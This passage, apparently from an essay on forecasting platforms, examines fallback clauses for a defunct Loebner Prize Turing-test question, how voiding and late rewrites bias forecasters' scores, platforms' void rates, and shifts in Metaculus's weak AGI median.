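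4. If the organisers have transferred the prize to a successor that keeps the 2018 format, its silver medal counts. Otherwise, the question resolves to the publication date of the first public test in which judges using this format give at least 40 verdicts on one program and choose it as the human in at least 40% of them. The test must take place after the fallback starts.
5. If nobody runs a test that qualifies under rule 4 within ten years of the start of the fallback, the question is void. If somebody does but no program passes before 2100, it resolves as "later than 2100".
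6. An administrator who has not forecast on the question will decide anything these rules do not cover.

The 40% pass mark is meant to keep the difficulty close to the original. A program that fools any one judge 40% of the time has a 52% chance of winning the silver medal under the usual two-out-of-four rule, and a 56% chance of reaching 40% over 40 verdicts, if the verdicts are independent. Using more verdicts also reduces the role of luck. A program that fools one judge in five has an 18% chance of winning the medal but only a 0.3% chance of passing the replacement, while a perfect imitator's chance rises from 69% to 92%.

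The two endings in rule 5 distinguish failure from a lack of evidence. "Later than 2100" is a true answer if researchers keep running the test and every program fails, but it may be false if nobody runs the test, because programs might have been good enough to pass for decades.

The fallback would have started in 2020, once 24 months had passed without a final in the 2018 format. The organiser's 2019 post was not a formal announcement, so it would not have started the fallback sooner. The Swansea exhibition used another format, so it would not have restarted the 24-month period. By then there was no successor contest, and any public test that met the conditions would have counted. If the trigger had required an announcement, forecasters might still have been predicting a Loebner medal in 2026.

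The deadline could also have switched the question to its fallback too early, if the organisers had merely postponed the contest because of the pandemic and restored the old format in 2021. A final with 40 verdicts on one program could still have counted as a public test, but the traditional final, with four judges, would have been too small.

A changed format is easier to handle. If the organisers had awarded a silver medal at Swansea, the original question, read literally, would have resolved to the date of the award. Under the redraft, the medal would not have counted, because no judge had compared a program with a person. A small change, such as cutting the conversations from 25 minutes to 20, would not have stopped a medal from counting.

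Jones and Bergen's experiment is a good example of a rival test. GPT-4.5 scored 73% in five-minute conversations, and GPT-5 scored 59% in 15-minute ones. Both scores are well above the 40% pass mark, but the conversations were too short to resolve the redrafted question. With a 15-minute minimum, it could have resolved in May 2026.

The minimum conversation length would be fair even if five minutes decided a question about AI, odd as that may seem, because forecasters would have seen the rule from the first day and its author could not have known which model would benefit.

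The redraft does well partly because its author already knows how the contest ended. It would still miss an important test, the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, because the bet's final session may include only nine verdicts on the computer. For that test to count, rule 4 would have to name it and give it a separate pass mark.

### Objections

A fallback clause can cover a failure even when its author could not have foreseen the cause. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI would remove persuasion from its safety framework while a question about its persuasion rating was open. The clause "If OpenAI stops issuing this rating, the question is void" would apply whether the company changed its policy, merged with another or closed.

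A question's author can also invite criticism before anyone forecasts. The creator of a Manifold market on the year artificial general intelligence will arrive told people not to trade until they had asked questions and he had clarified the rules. When one person pointed out that an honest AI would fail a Turing test by admitting what it was, the creator suggested having the human participants pretend to be machines. Another person asked whether a system would count if it could meet the criteria but nobody had tested it, and he leaned towards no.

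He also promised to let someone else make the final decision if necessary, which was sensible because he was betting in the market himself. This approach delays the forecast, because a market without traders doesn't produce one. Some people will also ignore the warning and trade anyway.

Forecasters may also not read long terms. The redrafted Loebner question has six rules, whereas the original conveyed its subject in one sentence. The five people who forecast on the original apparently did not notice that the contest had ended, so they probably would not all have studied a clause about what happened next. More rules also give the author more chances to make a mistake like the one in Kalshi's formula.

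A short summary of the fallback clause in the question's title helps, as in "or pass an equivalent test if the contest ends". Platforms can also adopt standard terms, as many firms did for LIBOR, so that regular users need to learn them only once. But standard terms can't name the best replacement for every contest, so an author would still have to name one.

Even careful readers may end up predicting the clause instead of the progress of AI. Suppose the question is whether any program will win a medal by 2030. A forecaster thinks the probability is 70% if the contest continues, but sees a 40% chance that it will close before anyone has won. If closure means No, she should forecast:

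0.6 × 0.7 = 42%

If the clause provides a slightly easier substitute, which she thinks a program would have an 80% chance of passing by then, her forecast should be:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 74%

Her opinion of AI is the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the 42% figure could easily conclude that she was pessimistic about chatbots.

A separate question about whether the source will close makes it easier to separate that risk from the chance of reaching the milestone. If forecasters put the chance of closure at 40%, a reader can divide the combined forecast of 42% by 0.6 to recover the original 70%. Traders already bet on whether sources will fail. Manifold's *CPI data released for October 2025?* was about whether the missing inflation figure would ever appear, and at one point traders gave it a 10% chance. Accrue's *BLS delays another CPI release before 2027?* lists a market on whether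 the bureau will miss another release date.

In September 2021, Metaculus could have added a companion to its Loebner Prize question, asking whether the contest would hold its next final by the end of 2022. Forecasters would then have had a reason to look for the date and might have discovered that nobody was planning a final.

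## What voiding and rewriting do to the forecasts

If a question's test disappears and the question has no fallback clause, its platform must void the question, rewrite it or find a substitute for the test. That choice can distort forecasts years in advance, because a forecaster who expects a void or a rewrite may get a better score by reporting something other than what they believe.

### How voiding can bias a forecast

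Metaculus scores only the questions that resolve, so a forecaster who cares about their score can ignore every future that ends in a void. Their best report is the chance of Yes among the remaining futures:

P(Yes | resolved) = P(resolved | Yes) × P(Yes) / P(resolved)

This follows from the log score. If *a* is the chance the question resolves Yes and *b* is the chance it resolves No, the expected score for reporting *r* is *a* ln *r* + *b* ln(1 − *r*). This score is highest when *r* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the formula above.

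Take a chatbot contest that will lose its sponsors if no program looks capable of winning. A forecaster sees a 30% chance that some program will be good enough for the medal by the deadline. (About 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve as Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so this is a typical figure.) If a program is good enough, she gives the contest a 90% chance of surviving to award the medal. If none is, she gives it only 50%, and she expects Metaculus to void the question if the contest closes. Her best report is:

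(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

A benchmark can produce the opposite bias. Publishers often retire a benchmark as systems approach its maximum score, so a question about whether the top score will pass 95% may be more likely to be voided if the answer would have been Yes. Suppose the question has a 50% chance of resolving if the answer is Yes and a 90% chance if it is No. A forecaster who thinks Yes has a 30% chance should then report 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or about 19%, which is the chance of Yes given that the question resolves.

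Voiding causes no bias if a question is equally likely to be voided whatever its answer would have been. A government shutdown that halts a data series probably comes close to meeting this condition, since the shutdown has little to do with what the data would have shown.

The incentive to adjust a forecast is also small. Reporting 44% instead of 30% in the contest example raises the expected Baseline score by less than four points, and most people probably don't bother. But honest forecasts bias the platform's track record instead. If forecasters report 30% on many contests like this one, 44% of those that resolve will resolve as Yes, and the forecasters will look too pessimistic about AI. On the benchmark questions they will look too optimistic.

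The voided persuasion question in the AI Digest survey may be a small example. Without it, all the survey's resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings resolved Yes. If it had been resolved No on a literal reading, the share of Yes resolutions would have been 75%.

### Questions that can end only in Yes or a void

If a question can never resolve No, P(resolved | No) is zero and the formula gives 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening loses nothing by reporting 99.9%, because the forecast gets nearly the maximum score if the event happens and isn't scored otherwise.

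Metaculus warns that a question of this kind "produces bad incentives if the question isn't Annulled". To be consistent, the platform would have to annul it even if the event clearly happened. That is hard on people who sincerely expected the event, but otherwise the platform would reward a bet that could not lose.

Questions about dates have a milder version of the problem, because an early date is more likely to arrive before a void does. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is 20 years away in the median case, with the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. That chance is about 3.4%. She also sees a 5% chance each year that the platform will void the question. Among the futures in which the question resolves, the median wait is:

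ln 2 / (0.035 + 0.051) ≈ 8 years

(The two numbers in the denominator are the yearly chances converted to continuous rates.) She would get the best expected score by reporting a median of eight years, although the median she believes is 20 years. Anyone who read her forecast as an estimate of when the milestone will arrive would be badly misled.

The weak AGI question is partly like this. It can in principle resolve as later than 2200, but nobody forecasting today will be alive to receive that score.

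### How many questions platforms void

The size of any bias depends on how many questions a platform voids. Metaculus has historically voided about 8%. If a forecaster believes the chance of a Yes is 30% and the chance of a void is 8%, the best forecast to report is 33% if every void replaces a No, and 24% if every void replaces a Yes. For an average question, the bias at a starting probability of 30% is therefore at most about six percentage points. The much larger bias in the contest example above required a 38% chance of a void.

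Bosse and colleagues estimated a lower rate for their software's questions, 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They present this as better than Metaculus's 8%, but that figure is just inside the interval. Their questions also ran for three months at most, so sources had less time to fail.

Two of the three failures in the 100-question check were mistakes in choosing a source. Such mistakes don't become more common as a question gets older, so multiplying the three-month failure rate would give a wrong estimate of how many questions fail in ten years.

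The same experiment suggests that the number of annulled questions depends on who resolves them. Three AI agents, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which settled their disagreements, annulled five. A rate of three in 100 would mean about 45. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A platform that used such agents could report very few annulled questions because its agents gave answers they should not have given.

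Neither rate is specific to AI. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 subjects, none of which was artificial intelligence, and their figure for Metaculus covers the whole site.

A tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus gives a loose upper limit on the share of questions that are voided. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The other 42 (38%) include some that were not yet due, so the share voided must have been below 38%, possibly far below.

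Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI questions that platforms voided because a test had disappeared, or of how many of those would otherwise have resolved Yes. The formula requires the second number. The cases in this field suggest that voided questions would usually have resolved No, since no Loebner silver medal was awarded and no Winograd contest took place in 2018, but these are only a handful of conspicuous failures.

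Few resolved AI questions remain for judging the forecasts. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Vasco Grilo listed average Brier scores for Metaculus's resolved AI questions. A year before resolution, the community prediction averaged 0.254 on 13 questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Metaculus's own weighted forecast did much better, at 0.107. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years before resolution.

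### What a late rewrite costs

A late rewrite can improve a question and still reward people who never read its original terms. Suppose the question is whether a system will pass an exam by December, and the developer must show that the exam was not in the training data. A forecaster who reads this carefully gives a 90% chance that a system will pass but only a 30% chance that its developer will then supply the proof, so she forecasts 27%. Another forecaster overlooks the requirement and forecasts 90%. If a rewrite later drops the requirement and a system passes, the second forecaster gets the better score.

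A system then passes and its developer supplies no proof. Just before resolving the question, an administrator decides whether to drop the requirement.

| Decision | Result | Careful forecaster | Careless forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the requirement | No | ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 | ln 0.10 ≈ −2.30 |
| Drop it | Yes | ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31 | ln 0.90 ≈ −0.11 |

If these were the only two forecasters, the edit would change the careful one's Peer score from +199 to −120, even though she was right about both the system and the developer.

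Metaculus's removal of the SAT limit from the weak AGI question could have a similar effect, though forecasters have had time to update their predictions since then. Withdrawing a forecast wouldn't undo the damage, because Metaculus still counts the days before the withdrawal.

Rewrites can also affect forecasts on other questions, because after seeing one requirement dropped, the careful forecaster may expect it to happen again. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that an administrator will drop the requirement in a similar question, her best forecast on it rises from 27% to about 59% (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.90), even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

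A platform could reduce the harm by scoring forecasts under the old wording for the days before an edit and under the new wording for the days after it. If nobody can establish the answer under the old wording, the platform could void only the earlier days. Voiding them is fairer than applying the new wording to the whole period, but it would discard the oldest forecasts, which are the most interesting ones on a long-range question.

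### What the weak AGI median measures

Forecasters on the weak AGI question have changed their minds a great deal. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of 2050 in early 2020 and a later drop from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

The median on Anthony's question has recently moved in both directions. In July 2025 it was 2 May 2027. By June 2026 it had moved more than a year later, although AI models had improved in the meantime. In the newest copy of Metaculus's list of AGI questions, it has moved most of the way back. That copy has no reliable date, but it appears to be more recent than the June copy because it shows more comments.

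| Copy | Weak AGI median | General AI median |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Not shown |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| After June 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The Loebner-style Turing test may explain the delay. If models keep improving but nobody stages the test, forecasters might reasonably push the date back, and the median would then partly reflect when they expect somebody to organise one.

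But a median also moves later when time passes and nothing happens. In July 2025, forecasters put 25% of their probability before 28 December 2025 and 50% before 2 May 2027. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly 34% before 20 June 2026. No system had qualified by then. Removing that 34% and leaving the rest unchanged puts the new median around early 2029. The actual median was June 2028, so the forecasters had become more optimistic about AI than their old forecast implied, even though their median had moved more than a year later.

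Metaculus's question about learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes shows the same effect. The median forecast was 27 July 2025 in December 2024 and 29 January 2026 by the following May, so it moved six months later in five months. One would expect this if nobody was trying the task, but also if people were trying and failing.

Opinions about AI in general also changed, for reasons unrelated to the Loebner Prize. Longterm Wiki's summary of a podcast episode recorded in January 2026 says that expected dates for AGI moved closer at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models impressed researchers, and further away in the second half of the year. The reasons it gives for the second shift include the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the difficulty of getting models to keep learning after training.

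The question about a long, adversarial Turing test slightly supports this explanation. Its median moved from 4 December 2028 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October, even though its criteria don't depend on a defunct contest. But someone still has to run a test, so the shift doesn't rule out the organisational explanation.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for the weak AGI question moved eight months later, while the median for the general AI question moved about four months earlier. Something specific to the weak AGI question, such as its Turing test, could have held it back. But the difference could also come from the passage of time, which affects a near date much more than a distant one. In October 2025 forecasters put only a quarter of their probability for general AI before October 2028, so very little of it could have been on dates that had passed by June.

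The general AI median is also noisy. It moved from April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's copy of 26 February 2026 to September 2032 in its copy of 15 March. A four-month change over most of a year is hard to interpret when the same median can move by seven months in under three weeks.

After June 2026, the weak AGI median moved more than nine months earlier and the general AI median more than two years earlier, most likely because forecasters had become more confident about AI progress. The passage of time can't move a median earlier, and a change to the weak AGI question's tests wouldn't explain the larger movement in the general AI question.

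There is little sign that they had the Loebner test in mind. On 30 October 2025, the page for Anthony's question listed five "key factors" that users had suggested might affect the date. They included a war over Taiwan, computing contracts and delays in connecting to the electricity grid, but not the missing contest. The list is weak evidence, because it was not a careful survey of opinion and also included, with 22 votes, an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

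Some people may have been forecasting something other than the written tests. In the comments on Leong's post, Jonathan Yan wondered why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the question was about its specific criteria, not weak AGI as such. Anyone who reads the question as Yan did will barely change their forecast in response to news about a Turing test.

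Losing the test could push the median either way, so the direction of a change can't settle the matter. Forecasters who expect Metaculus to wait for somebody to stage a test should choose later dates. Those who expect an easier substitute should choose earlier dates. So should those who expect the question to be voided and want the best score, as in the 20-year example.

Separate questions would help to distinguish these explanations. Metaculus already has conditional pairs, in which users forecast one yes-or-no question twice, once for if another question resolves as Yes and once for if it resolves as No. The site could ask whether anyone will hold a Loebner-style test by the end of 2027, and then whether a system will meet all the weak AGI criteria by the end of 2028. If people think the lack of a test is the main obstacle, their two forecasts for the second question should be far apart.

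The gap would somewhat overstate the test's importance, since a company is more likely to pay for a test it expects to pass. A public announcement that someone had funded a test would provide another check. Forecasters must have been worrying about the test if the weak AGI median moved sharply on that news alone, and were probably predicting something else if it barely moved.

Metaculus also voids forecasts on purpose in conditional pairs. If nobody holds a test, it annuls the forecast that assumed the test would be held and scores only the other. This doesn't mislead anyone, because the assumption is stated beside the forecast. The weak AGI question, however, gives readers one date and doesn't show how many forecasters assumed that somebody would run the test.
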